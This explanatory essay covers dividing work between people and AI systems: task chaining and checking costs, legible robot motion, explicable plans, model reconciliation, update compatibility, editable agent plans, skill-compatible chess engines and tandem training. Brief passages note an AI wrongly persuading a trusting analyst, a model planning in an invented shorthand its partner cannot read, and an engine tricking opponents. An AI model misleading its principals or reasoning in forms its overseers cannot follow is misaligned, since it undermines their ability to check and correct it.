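In the longer run, a firm can also change which worker does what, so the model includes skill as well as time. A worker's wage is the sum of the skills her tasks require, and passing work to another worker takes additional time. In one example, the first of two steps is quick but needs a skill of 5 and is hard for an AI. The second is slow by hand, needs a skill of 2 and is easy for an AI. As the AI's quality $\alpha$ rises from 0.25 to about 0.77, the cost falls gently from 18 to about 12.5, because the AI does only the second step. Above 0.77, it is cheaper to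 have the AI do both steps in a chain, and the cost drops steeply towards 2. Improvements in the AI can therefore change very little for a long time, until a small one changes who does most of the job.

The worker who remains in that example has a skill of 2 and approves the result of a step that needs a skill of 5. This works in the model because she only has to judge the last output. In a real office, it would be safe only if a mistake in the first step showed up in the second.

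### Three steps of the sales report

The analyst can use the model for her own work. Suppose three of her steps are cleaning the table, deciding which unusual orders to leave out of the trend, and drawing the charts. By hand, the cleaning takes two hours and the charts take one, so she gives both to the AI. Deciding which orders to leave out takes her 20 minutes.

Writing the request and checking one attempt by the AI takes 13.5 minutes for the cleaning, 22.5 for the unusual orders and 13.5 for the charts. The unusual orders take longer because she has to look at each one again, which is most of the work of deciding about it. If this step is considered alone, she should do it herself.

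Now suppose the AI could run all three steps as a chain, and checking the whole chain takes 30 minutes. This departs from Demirer and colleagues' rule, which would count only the 13.5 minutes it takes to check the charts. The analyst has to check some of the earlier work too, because a chart looks the same whether or not the AI was right to leave out a large order from Norway.

| Expected minutes of the analyst's time | 90% success per step | 80% success per step |
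|---|---|---|
| AI does each step, with a check after each | 55 | 62 |
| Analyst does the middle step by hand | 50 | 54 |
| AI does all three as a chain, 30-minute check | 41 | 59 |
| AI does all three as a chain, check of the charts only | 19 | 26 |

If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, all three succeed together with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729. The analyst then needs 1.37 attempts on average, which take 41 minutes at 30 minutes each. If she does the middle step herself, the other two take 15 minutes each with repeats, and the total is 50 minutes. At 80 per cent, the chain succeeds about half the time and takes 59 minutes on average, compared with 54 if she does the middle step by hand. The two arrangements take equal time at about 83 per cent. Under the original rule the chain would be much faster in both columns, so the result depends heavily on how much of the chain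 somebody has to check.

Whether the analyst should hand over the middle step can depend on how reliably the AI does the steps on either side of it. If the AI succeeds at each of the three steps 90 per cent of the time, she should hand the middle one over. If its success rate on the two neighbouring steps falls to 75 per cent and stays at 90 on the middle one, the chain takes 59 minutes, and she should do the middle step herself, which reduces the total to 56.

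Changing the form of the AI's output can also change which steps it should take. If the AI lists each excluded order with a reason, and this cuts the time to check the chain from 30 minutes to 25, the chain takes 49 minutes at 80 per cent success, which is less than if she does the middle step by hand. A record of each step would also let her restart the chain at the step that failed, whereas the model always restarts from the beginning.

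These figures hold only if she recognises every failure. If her check misses one faulty chain in five, about 7 per cent of the results she accepts will be wrong at 90 per cent success, and about 16 per cent at 80 per cent. She should weigh the time a chain saves against these mistakes, which reach the meeting.

The model also assumes that failures are independent. If the AI misunderstands what counts as a refund, it may get the cleaning and the unusual orders wrong together. Because these failures overlap, the chain succeeds more often than multiplying the steps' success rates suggests. But rerunning the chain may not help, because the AI could misunderstand refunds the same way every time.

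### Do people use AI in chains?

Demirer and colleagues looked for chains in records of real use. They took roughly 18,000 tasks in 872 occupations from O\*NET, the US database of occupations, and counted a task as done by AI if it appeared, with enough detail to classify, in Anthropic's published data on conversations with its Claude models. Then they used a language model to put each occupation's tasks into a sensible order.

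Tasks done by AI were next to each other more often than in a thousand random reorderings, but the average run of AI tasks was only 1.45 tasks long, so single tasks were still common. A task was 12 percentage points more likely to be done by AI if the one just before it was. Among tasks of the same detailed type in different occupations, the gap shrank to 5 points, and whether AI did a task two places away made no difference.

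The model also predicts that AI will do less of a job if the tasks that suit it are scattered. When the researchers defined suitable tasks broadly, AI use was lower in occupations where those tasks were scattered, after controlling for how many of the occupation's tasks were suitable. With a stricter definition, they could not distinguish the effect from zero.

This evidence is suggestive at best, and Demirer and colleagues don't claim that it shows cause and effect. Nobody observed the order in which people did the tasks. The data don't show whether anyone checked the work between tasks, which distinguishes a chain from a series of single steps. People might use Claude for the next task simply because they already have it open. When the researchers counted only tasks that people had mostly delegated outright, the effects were smaller and often not significant.

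### Who should go first?

In the chaining model the steps have a fixed order, but people can often choose the order, especially when both parties are working out a plan. The analyst might outline the presentation and have the AI develop it, or ask the AI for twenty possible slides and pick the best. *Modelling AI-Human Collaboration as a Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Sen and Jakkaraju, 2025) compared such arrangements in a computer simulation.

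The simulated human and AI each make a series of yes-or-no decisions and receive a payoff for the combination. The model has three main settings. $N$ is the number of decisions a party can make, and it is always larger for the AI. $K$ is how strongly one party's decisions depend on each other. When $K$ is high, a party can get stuck with a mediocre combination that no single change would improve. $C$ is how much the second party's work depends on the first's. If $C$ is 5, the second party starts from five decisions the first has made.

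The human also gives more weight to recent decisions, which represents settling for something good enough, while the AI gives all its earlier decisions equal weight, however many there are.

When the tasks were separate ($C=0$), the AI mostly made the human's contribution less valuable, with some exceptions. For instance, if the human's task was simple, the pair did best when the AI searched only somewhat more broadly than the human.

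When the tasks depended on each other, the study's highest joint payoff came when a high-performing human went first, the AI refined the result, and the dependence was strong. This goes against the common advice to have an AI generate many options and a person choose among them. When the AI went first, the pair did best at moderate dependence. At very high dependence, the joint payoff fell quickly because the human gave too much weight to the latest decisions and undid some of the AI's work.

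When a low-performing human went first, an AI that searched at random did better than the methodical one, because the methodical AI built on the human's poor decisions while the random one sometimes escaped them. If the analyst has chosen the wrong story for the meeting, an AI that follows her outline faithfully will give her a polished version of it.

No real person or AI system took part in the study, and some of the result follows from its assumptions. A party that puts too much weight on recent decisions will do more damage if it goes last. The study also assumes that the AI's method works as consistently on large problems as on small ones, which may not be true of actual systems. Nobody in the simulation spends time checking. If the AI goes last in an office, the analyst still has to read what it produced, which adds a third step. The finding is a good reason to try a human-first order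 on work where early choices shape everything later, such as outlining a presentation, but a much weaker reason to do so when cleaning a table.

### What people want to hand over

People may not accept the quickest division. In *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) collected 100 tasks from research papers, the media and everyday life, and asked people how much of each they would want an AI to do. They also asked about four factors that might explain the answers: the person's motivation to do the task, its difficulty, its risk, and trust in an AI to do it.

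Most people preferred to lead and have the AI assist, and few wanted it to have full control. Of the four factors, trust was the most closely related to how much they would delegate. This correlation doesn't show that raising people's trust would make them delegate more. The survey also predates the AI systems that most people now know.

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope, Jiang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from their own jobs, and had AI experts judge what the technology could do. The workers favoured having an AI agent automate about 46 per cent of the tasks. Their most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work.

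Workers also rated how much human involvement each task should have. In about 45 per cent of the occupations, they most often chose an equal partnership. On nearly half the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought was necessary. They may enjoy the work, fear for their jobs, or know about parts of a task that its description leaves out. The survey can't fully separate these reasons, and a firm that treated every gap as resistance to change would overlook what workers know about the task.

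Both surveys covered tasks one at a time, so they can't show what people would say about a chain of tasks. In the sales report, the analyst may be glad to give up the cleaning and the charts but want to keep the decision about unusual orders, the most interesting of the three steps. At 90 per cent success per step, keeping that decision adds nine minutes a month to her work.

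## How can a machine choose actions its partner expects?

After the analyst hands over the cleaning, the AI can do it in several ways that would give her an accurate table. To pick the one she expects, it needs an estimate of her expectations and a rule for weighing them against efficiency. Roboticists worked out both for robot arm movements. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions to reach a goal, then did the same for whole tasks.

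### Reaching for one of two cups

Two cups stand close together on a table, and a robot reaches for the one on the right. Someone who knows the target expects the hand to go straight there, but someone who doesn't has to work it out from the hand's movement. A straight reach gives that person little information at first, because the straight paths to the two cups nearly coincide. If the hand swings out to the right, that person understands almost at once, but the one who already knew the target sees a pointless detour.

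*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines the two properties separately. A motion is predictable if an observer who knows the goal would think it the most probable one. It is legible if an observer can quickly infer the true goal from the part seen so far. The longer journal version, *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014), illustrates the difference with handwriting. People take care to write legibly for others, but in a diary they use their usual scrawl, which a friend who opened it would expect.

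Their model assumes that observers expect efficient movement. Let $C[\xi]$ be the cost of a path $\xi$, such as its length. The predictability score is $\exp(-C[\xi])$, so the cheapest path scores highest. For legibility, the robot uses Bayes' rule to estimate what an observer believes after seeing the hand move from its start $S$ to a point $Q$:

$$P(G\mid \xi_{S\to Q})\ \propto\ P(\xi_{S\to Q}\mid G)\,P(G)$$

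$P(G)$ is how likely goal $G$ seemed beforehand. The other factor is large if the movement so far would be an efficient start on the way to $G$. The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal $G^*$ over the whole movement, as *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) sets out:

$$\text{Legibility}(\xi)=\frac{\int_0^T P(G^*\mid \xi_{0\to t})\,f(t)\,dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\,dt}$$

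The weight $f(t)$ is larger early on, so a path earns more by revealing the goal soon.

A simplified calculation shows the conflict. The cups are 10 cm apart and 40 cm in front of the hand, each centimetre of path carries a penalty of one unit, and the calculation includes only the shortest way on from each point. When the hand has moved 10 cm forward on the straight path to the right-hand cup, an observer gives that cup a probability of 60 per cent. If the hand is 5 cm further to the right at that point, the probability is 88 per cent. The detour makes the whole path only 1.5 cm longer, but cuts its predictability score to about a fifth of the straight path's.

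Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction on 432 people recruited online. They made videos of a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, and a human, each reaching for one of two nearby objects. They cropped out the human's head so that the eyes wouldn't reveal the goal. Each character made a direct reach and an exaggerated one. Some participants knew the goal, drew the path they expected, and rated how well each video matched it on a scale from 1 to 7. Others weren't told the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew it.

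The direct reach matched expectations better, by an average of 0.8 points. The exaggerated reach scored higher on a measure that rewarded early correct guesses, at 6.75 against 5.73 (random guessing would have scored about 2.5). Both effects were small, and the choice of path explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in each measure. The predictability result held clearly for the dot. The paper reports that it also held for the human, but gives a p-value of 0.28, which is far from significant unless it is a misprint.

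The prediction failed for HERB, because people found the exaggerated reach at least as expected as the direct one. The researchers then asked five other people how HERB would reach for the object and got five different answers. One thought its large hand would knock over the other object unless it came from the side, and another expected it to grasp the bottle from above. People share a rough idea of how a human arm moves but not of how this robot moves, and they probably agree even less about how an AI cleans a table.

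Exaggeration also has a limit. In a second experiment, with 297 usable responses, legibility rose as the path moved further from the direct one, then levelled off. In a follow-up, people who watched the first half of the most extreme path were less confident about the goal than those who watched a moderate one, and more inclined to think the robot was going for neither object.

Later studies confirmed that legible motion conveys a robot's intent better, according to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025). *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that predictable and legible motion improved performance, trust and comfort when people and a robot did a physical task together.

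An analyst who asks an AI for a clean table knows its goal, so she needs it to act predictably. If she only wrote "get this ready for Thursday", she might not know whether the AI was cleaning the table or building the slides. The AI could show her it was building the slides by opening the slide template first, even if that was a small detour. An AI that works in text can also state its goal, which takes less effort than a detour. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends such cues for robots whose motion is ambiguous, but warns against using them to make up for behaviour that people can't follow.

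### Choosing the plan the person would have expected

When a robot reaches for something, a straight line is a reasonable guess at what people expect, but whole tasks have no such default. In *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015) imagine a robot that has to darken a room and can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving about, breaking the bulbs may take the least effort, but the people in the room may not know about the trouble and would much prefer either of the other options.

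The robot therefore needs two models. One describes what it can do and what each action costs. The other describes what the person thinks it can do, and so which plan the person expects. A plan is *explicable* to the extent that it is close to the expected one. The robot chooses the plan $\pi$ that minimises

$$cost(\pi)+\alpha\cdot dist(\pi,\pi_H)$$

where $\pi_H$ is the plan the person expects, $dist$ measures how far the two plans differ, and $\alpha$ is the weight on that difference.

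Suppose the AI has two plans for cleaning the sales table. Plan A takes 10 minutes and departs from the analyst's expectations in four steps. Plan B takes 12 minutes and departs in one. The weight $\alpha$ is the number of extra minutes the AI should accept to avoid one surprising step, so the totals are $10+4\alpha$ for A and $12+\alpha$ for B. B has the lower total when $\alpha$ is above two thirds. If the analyst spends two minutes puzzling over each surprise, $\alpha$ is 2, and the AI should choose B because its total is 14 and A's is 18. If nobody looks at the steps and only the finished table matters, $\alpha$ should be close to zero and the AI should choose A.

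Because $\pi_H$ is in the person's head, Zhang and colleagues approximated the distance by learning from labels. A person follows a plan one action at a time and labels each action with the task it seems to serve, such as collecting a sample or storing it. If a rover drives to the next square and straight back for no apparent reason, the return move gets no label. The explicability score is the share of actions that get a label. A statistical model learns to predict the labels, so the planner can score a plan before anyone has seen it.

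Researchers tested this with a robot that built towers from blocks. The blocks looked alike, but some were heavier and took the robot more effort to lift. Thirteen people watched videos of eight tasks, each done once with the plan that took the least effort and once with an explicable plan. They could see a purpose in 77.8 per cent of the actions in the least-effort plans and 97.3 per cent of those in the explicable plans. On average, they rated the least-effort plans 6.92 out of 10 for comprehensibility and the explicable plans 9.65. In separate simulations of a rover, a planner that considered how easily people could foresee its next task needed an average of 24.6 steps, compared with 23.1 for a planner that considered only effort.

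The team chose test tasks in which the most efficient plan was likely to look odd, so the gap would probably be smaller across ordinary tasks. Participants only watched, so the experiment can't show whether anyone worked better alongside the explicable robot.

Explicable plans can still be hard to predict. The analyst might accept the cleaning steps in any of ten orders without being able to say which step comes next. The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) distinguishes predictability from explicability, calling the start of a plan predictable if it leaves few ways to reach the goal. An AI could make its plans more predictable by always correcting dates first, then names, then duplicates, even if another order would be just as good.

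### Correcting the person's expectation instead

In one of the block tasks, the explicable plan had the robot lift a heavy block, while the plan that took the least work left it in place and stacked the light ones on top. The robot did the extra work only because the viewers couldn't tell that the block was heavy, and it would have been easier to let them know.

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) worked out how a machine can decide what to tell a person who expects a different plan. In their example, a robot called Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. To carry a block, it plans to pick the block up, tuck, move, and put the block down. A person who doesn't know about the balance problem expects the same plan without the tuck. The robot can't safely do that, so it keeps its plan and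 tells the person one fact, that it can move only with its arm tucked. A person who adds that fact to what they already believe can work out the robot's plan themselves.

In *model reconciliation*, the machine has its own model of the task and a copy of the person's. An explanation is a set of corrections to the person's model. It is complete if no other plan is better than the machine's in the corrected model. The machine searches for the smallest complete set, so that the person doesn't have to hear every difference between the models. In tests on standard planning problems, the researchers removed ten facts from the person's model of a block-stacking task, and restoring two or three was enough to justify the plan. For a delivery task with five facts missing, the machine had to restore at least four.

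The shortest explanation may stop making sense of the plan once the person learns more about the robot. For example, the person might later learn that Fetch must also crouch before it moves. They would then wonder why the plan has no separate crouching step, because nobody told them that tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A longer explanation would cover both facts, and the plan would then make sense whatever else the person learned about the robot. The program can search for such explanations, but the search usually takes much longer.

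Even the shortest explanations can take a long time to find. On one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds when the two models differed in three facts and nearly two hours when they differed in ten. The method also assumes the machine knows the person's model exactly and the person can plan as well as the machine. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls the first assumption unrealistic for robots that help people at home, since people don't want to list everything they believe. Its method uses a language model to infer how the user's beliefs probably differ from the robot's, based on the user's question and the robot's records.

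*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes studies with maps in which participants understood such explanations and considered them necessary. It also suggests that a machine may not generally need an optimal plan to have something worth explaining. The analyst would probably accept a good reason for an odd step without proof that every alternative was worse.

A more serious weakness is that these corrections change only the person's beliefs. If the AI wrongly believes that negative amounts are typing errors, it will give that as its reason for deleting them, and an analyst who trusts it may give up a correct belief about refunds. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a dialogue that can change either the person's mental model or the robot's. The person can start it by interrupting, and the robot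 can start it when the person does something that contradicts its expectations, as when the analyst restores a row the AI deleted.

Changing the plan is better when the expected plan is only slightly less efficient, or when the partner is busy and unlikely to work with the machine again. Explaining is better when the expected plan is dangerous or much less efficient, or when the same surprise would otherwise recur. With $\alpha$ at 2, plan B counts as 14 minutes every month, while plan A counts as 10 if an explanation removes all four surprises, a saving of four minutes a month. If giving and absorbing the explanation takes 12 minutes, the savings make up for that time after three months, but they never do if the table goes to a different colleague each month.

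This calculation applies only to what the analyst predicts. If the finance department requires the columns in a certain order, the AI can explain to her why it changed them, but the table still breaks the rule. The AI must consider only plans that meet such requirements, whatever the value of $\alpha$.

### When an update breaks what people have learned

When a developer replaces the model behind an AI, some of what people have learned to expect from it stops being true, even if the new model is better. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to hospital. The AI is right 95 per cent of the time, and after a year she knows she can rely on it for elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98 per cent, but its remaining errors are now among elderly patients,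 whose predictions she has stopped checking.

To measure this, they count the cases the old model $h_1$ got right and ask what share of them the new model $h_2$ also gets right. If $R_1$ is the set of cases that $h_1$ gets right, $R_1\cap R_2$ is the set that both models get right, and vertical bars count the cases in a set, the *compatibility score* is

$$\text{Compatibility}=\frac{|R_1\cap R_2|}{|R_1|}$$

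A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors. But the score can be high even when the update causes problems for the doctor. If the old version was right about 95 of her 100 patients and the update gets two of those 95 wrong, the score is 93 out of 95, or 0.98. If she trusts the AI only for her 20 elderly patients and both new errors are among them, it is now wrong about one in ten of those patients. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define compatibility for a single user, which counts only the cases where that user trusts the AI.

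In an online game designed to study the effect, paid workers decided whether objects were defective, with help from an AI called Marvin. The right answers were random, so nobody could learn to judge the objects. Players could learn only which objects Marvin got wrong, such as every blue square. Accepting a right answer from Marvin earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Players could instead have the right answer computed, but this earned nothing. Marvin started at 80 per cent accuracy, so a player who always accepted its answer would earn nothing on average.

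The game lasted 150 rounds. At round 75, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent. Some players got a compatible update, after which Marvin made errors only in some of the cases it had got wrong before, such as small blue squares. Others got an incompatible update, which introduced some new errors. Compatible updates improved the team's results. Teams with an incompatible update did worse than teams whose Marvin stayed at 80 per cent, because the players had to relearn when to trust it.

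Based on the payments, a player who knows exactly when the old Marvin fails earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. In the worst case, all the updated Marvin's errors fall where she used to trust it. She then accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones in every 100 objects, and her average drops to 0.2 cents until she notices. That update has a compatibility score of 0.81. If the penalty for mistakes were small, though, she might hardly notice the change.

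Ordinary retraining can produce much lower scores. The researchers trained models to predict reoffending, death in hospital and failure to repay a loan, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second models were better overall, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. In the worst case, the new model was wrong on 60 per cent of the cases the old model had got right. Many real updates involve a smaller change in training data, so these figures may exaggerate the usual problem.

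Their remedy adds a second penalty to training:

$$L_c=L+\lambda_c\cdot \mathbb 1(h_1(x)=y)\cdot L(x,y,h_2)$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary loss, $y$ is the right answer, and the indicator $\mathbb 1$ is 1 only when the old model was right. If $\lambda_c$ is 1, a mistake on an example the old model got right counts double. The new model can still correct the old one's mistakes. In the tests, a moderate penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but requiring high compatibility could reduce accuracy considerably. Training the new model to imitate the old one's confidence worked less well.

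A developer could instead tell users what has changed, but Bansal and colleagues point out that updates may be too frequent for that and the changes impossible to summarise in terms people understand. Their score also measures only whether answers are right, so an update that renamed column F in every sales table could still score 1. A developer could use the same ratio for form by measuring what share of the outputs that used to fit the template still do.

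### Showing the plan before carrying it out

Explicable planning and model reconciliation both depend on guessing what the person thinks. A language-model agent can avoid much of this guesswork by writing its plan in ordinary language and letting the person change it before work begins.

The study *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) built an assistant for everyday tasks in this way. A language model drafts a plan as a hierarchy of steps, which the user can edit, for instance by splitting one step into two. The model then carries out the plan one main step at a time, turning each into a single action and filling in the details, with the user involved throughout. In the sales report, the analyst could split "remove duplicates" into "list possible duplicates" and "delete those with the same order number and date", which would let her check the list before anything is deleted.

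The way people give feedback on a plan may matter too. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) compares people's efficiency, effort and success when using two versions of a planning system called AMBIPOM. Each participant used both. The simpler version offers the kinds of feedback and editing found in earlier systems. The full version also lets people attach comments to particular parts of the plan and make larger changes to its structure. In principle, targeted comments should reduce checking. If the analyst tells the AI in general terms to keep the refunds, it may rewrite all eight steps, and she has to reread them all. If she attaches the comment to step three and the AI changes only that step, she can skip the other seven.

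People can see an AI's assumptions in a plan only if the plan states them. An analyst may approve the step "Correct invalid amounts" without realizing that the AI counts negative amounts, including refunds, as invalid. She is more likely to catch the mistake if the step includes an example from her own data, such as one refund and what the AI would do to it.

Halfway through, the AI may also learn something that nobody knew when she approved the plan, for example, that the northern office sent two versions of its file. It no longer has to guess $\pi_H$, because it has the plan she approved. It can compare possible revisions by how much work each would take and how far each departs from that plan, and show her only the steps that would change.

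## How can an AI leave work that a weaker partner can continue?

The AI can leave the analyst with work she can't continue, even when she has approved its plan. Suppose it calculates each region's sales with one long nested formula, and the September figures are right. In October the company opens a fifth office, and she has to extend a formula she doesn't understand. If the AI had used one simple column per step, the sheet would have looked clumsier, but she could have added the office herself in five minutes.

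Chess players often meet this problem when they take advice from engines, programs that now play far better than any person. According to *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024), players who adopt an engine's move often can't follow it up. The move may be the best on the board, but only for someone who can find the strong moves that have to come after it.

An agent has *skill-compatibility* if it can play strongly and still leave positions from which a weaker partner can continue well. Unlike explicability, which measures how far a plan departs from the expected one, skill-compatibility depends on how the work turns out after the handoff.

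Suppose a strong player can choose between two moves. The first gives an 80 per cent chance of winning if the strong player continues, but only 50 per cent if a weak partner does. The second gives 74 and 66 per cent. A strong player who will finish the game alone should choose the first. If a coin toss decides who continues, the second is better, because it gives an average chance of winning of 70 per cent, compared with 65 for the first. To work this out, the strong player has to know how the weak one would play.

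### An engine that makes human mistakes

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) showed that weakening a strong chess engine gives a poor imitation of a weak player. They took games from Lichess, a free chess site that rates players by their results, and sorted them into nine groups by the players' ratings, from 1100 to 1900. Then they counted how often various engines chose the same move as the human player in about 500,000 positions per group.

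A weakened chess engine may lose as often as a weak person, but it makes different mistakes. People usually weaken Stockfish, a leading engine, by limiting how many moves ahead it searches. The limited versions chose the same move as the human player between 33 and 41 per cent of the time. All of them matched strong players better than weak ones, and the strongest version was the best predictor of almost every player, even fairly weak ones. Leela, an engine that learns by playing against itself, reached 46 per cent at most, and one version matched players rated 1100, 1500 and 1900 equally often.

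McIlroy-Young and colleagues' own engine, Maia, has the same kind of neural network as Leela but is trained to predict the move a person would make instead of the best move. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games by people of similar rating. Maia doesn't search ahead, because searching made its predictions worse. Its versions matched human moves 46 to 53 per cent of the time, and each did best on players rated close to those it was trained on. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting people's blunders.

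Maia still fails to predict about half of all moves. Its successor *Maia-2* (2024) covers all skill levels with a single model. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes an engine that also imitates how long people think and when they resign. When it played against people rated from 1000 to 2600 online, its skill differed from theirs by an average of only 49 rating points, but it did not play as their partner.

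Likewise, to leave a sales report table that a new analyst can finish, an AI needs to know where new analysts make mistakes, which may not be where a less capable AI makes them.

### Two games for unequal partners

Hamade and colleagues used Maia as the weak partner in two team versions of chess. Each team paired a strong engine with Maia 1100, which plays like someone at about the 20th percentile of Lichess players.

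In the first game, a coin toss before each move decides whether the strong engine or its weaker partner, Maia, plays it. The partners can't consult each other. The strong engine therefore can't choose when to hand over, and Maia may have to continue from any position it leaves.

The second game is a popular variant called hand and brain. The strong partner, the brain, names a type of piece, such as a knight. The weak partner, the hand, chooses which knight to move and where. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he is the brain for a weaker player, he often picks a move that isn't the best but suits his partner. The equivalent in the sales report would be for the AI to narrow the unusual orders down to one region and leave the analyst to decide which to exclude.

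The researchers built three kinds of strong partner. One, the *tree agent*, adds a search to Maia. It explores the positions that Maia's predicted moves lead to and evaluates them with Maia's own estimates, so it favours moves that work out well among players like Maia. It doesn't use a stronger engine.

The *expector* calculates what is likely to happen over the next two moves, one by the opponents and one by its own team. In the coin-toss game, there are four equally likely combinations of players for those moves. The expector picks the move $m$ with the highest average probability of winning, $w$:

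$$m^*=\arg\max_m\ \mathbb E_{s\in\{00,01,10,11\}}\left[w\mid m,s\right]$$

In each pair of digits, 0 means the weak partner plays and 1 means the strong partner plays. The expector needs models of the other three players to simulate their moves, and it uses Leela to judge the resulting positions. In hand and brain, it names the piece type for which Maia's likely moves have the best average result.

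The *attuned agent* starts as Leela and trains further on 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia. It doesn't have to simulate its partner before every move, and Hamade and colleagues consider it the most practical of the three to adapt to other settings.

Each agent then played with Maia against a team of Leela and Maia. The table gives its team's share of the points, counting a draw as half a win, so equal teams would score 50 per cent. The last column gives the agent's share when it played ordinary chess against Leela with no partners.

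| Strong partner | Coin-toss game | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree agent | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% (coin-toss version) |
| Attuned agent | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% (coin-toss version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |
| Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

All three agents are better partners than Leela, although Leela easily beats each of them when playing alone. The tree agent hardly ever takes a point from Leela in ordinary chess, but with Maia as the hand, its team wins 60 per cent of the points. A second Maia in the strong partner's seat loses badly (bottom row), so being weaker than Leela is not enough to make an agent a better partner.

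### Helping a partner and tricking an opponent

To find the source of the expector's advantage, Hamade and colleagues measured how much each move in the coin-toss game reduced the team's probability of winning. The expector lost an average of 1.37 percentage points per move and the opposing Leela lost 1.16, so the expector itself played slightly worse. But the expector's Maia lost 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's Maia. This 0.84-point difference more than made up for the expector's 0.21-point disadvantage.

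An agent can create this difference by helping its own Maia or by tricking the other one. The expector did both. The opposing Maia lost 1.38 points more when it moved right after the expector than when it moved right after the expector's partner. Leela had no such effect on the Maia it faced. The expector also improved its own Maia's next move by 1.88 points when the opposing Leela had moved in between, while Leela improved its partner's by only 0.12. The other two agents relied more on choices whose effects appeared many moves later.

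Tricking is no use to the analyst, because she has no opponent at the office. To separate the two effects, the researchers built one expector that only tricked and another that only helped. In the coin-toss game, the one that tricked scored 62.5 per cent and the one that helped scored 57 per cent. The lower score is a better guide to what the method could offer people who share work, and it is a much smaller advantage than the 66.5 per cent in the table.

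In hand and brain, the tree agent was the most successful. When it named the piece, Maia's moves were slightly worse on average than the ones Maia would have chosen without instructions, but the team won because its moves led the opponents into mistakes. Only the expector's choice of piece improved its partner's moves, by about 0.3 points.

The agents also depended on an accurate model of the partner. Hamade and colleagues replaced the standard Maia with 23 versions that each imitated a particular Lichess player. The expector still predicted their moves using the standard Maia closest in rating. Its median score fell to 53.3 per cent, though it clearly won with 18 of the 23. The expector and the attuned agent had both adapted to Maia's style as well as its strength, so when the partner was a weakened Stockfish about as strong as Maia 1100, each scored 44 per cent and lost.

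All the weak partners were engines, including the 23 that imitated real players. Hamade and colleagues left tests with people for later research, so their results don't show that a person could continue from these positions any better than from Leela's. In Advanced Chess, a player can consult an engine during the game. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) describes Kasparov's account, in which people who were good at managing several engines could make up for weaker chess of their own. That account is about how well people can use engines, so it doesn't show how well an engine can prepare a position for a person.

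### Written solutions that a weaker model can finish

Ashton Anderson, one of the chess researchers, has since helped apply the coin toss to written reasoning. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone proving a formula for the sum of the first $n$ whole numbers with an AI's help. The AI might begin by defining a generating function, a correct but advanced technique that its partner may not know. If it begins a proof by induction instead, most people who have studied some mathematics can take over.

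In *tandem training*, a strong and a weak language model write a solution together, with a coin toss deciding which model writes each unit of text, such as a word. Only the strong model learns, and it earns a reward only when the joint solution has a correct answer. It therefore earns more reward if it writes things the weak model can continue, and nobody has to define in advance what a clear solution looks like.

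West and colleagues tried this on grade-school mathematics. Their strong model had learned to put its calculations in special brackets, which the weak model didn't use. Within 20 training updates, the strong model's use of the brackets fell from 99 per cent to zero, but the strong model remained more accurate than the weak one.

*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to competition mathematics and longer reasoning. The paper points out that GPT-6 Astra, one of the most capable current models, plans its moves in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark's puzzle games in an algebraic shorthand it invented. A partner taking over halfway through such a plan would first have to decipher it.

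The weak model was a frozen copy of the strong one from before training. The coin toss came between words because a strong model could avoid handoffs between longer units, such as sentences, by never finishing one. Working alone, the tandem-trained model did about as well as one trained in the ordinary way. When each alternated with the weak model, one reasoning step at a time, the tandem-trained model kept 99.8 per cent of its solo score and the ordinarily trained model kept 94.3 per cent. The score counted a problem as solved if any of four attempts was right.

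The improvement is useful but modest, because the ordinary model was already fairly easy to continue from. The partner was also an earlier version of the same model, unlike the analyst. Jiao and colleagues caution that a correct joint answer doesn't prove that the weak model understood the strong one's steps. The weak model may have corrected a mistake or worked out part of the problem independently.

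### Cooking with real people

Researchers have tested people as partners in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. The team earns 20 points per soup. In some kitchens the cooks easily get in each other's way, and in another neither can make a soup alone.

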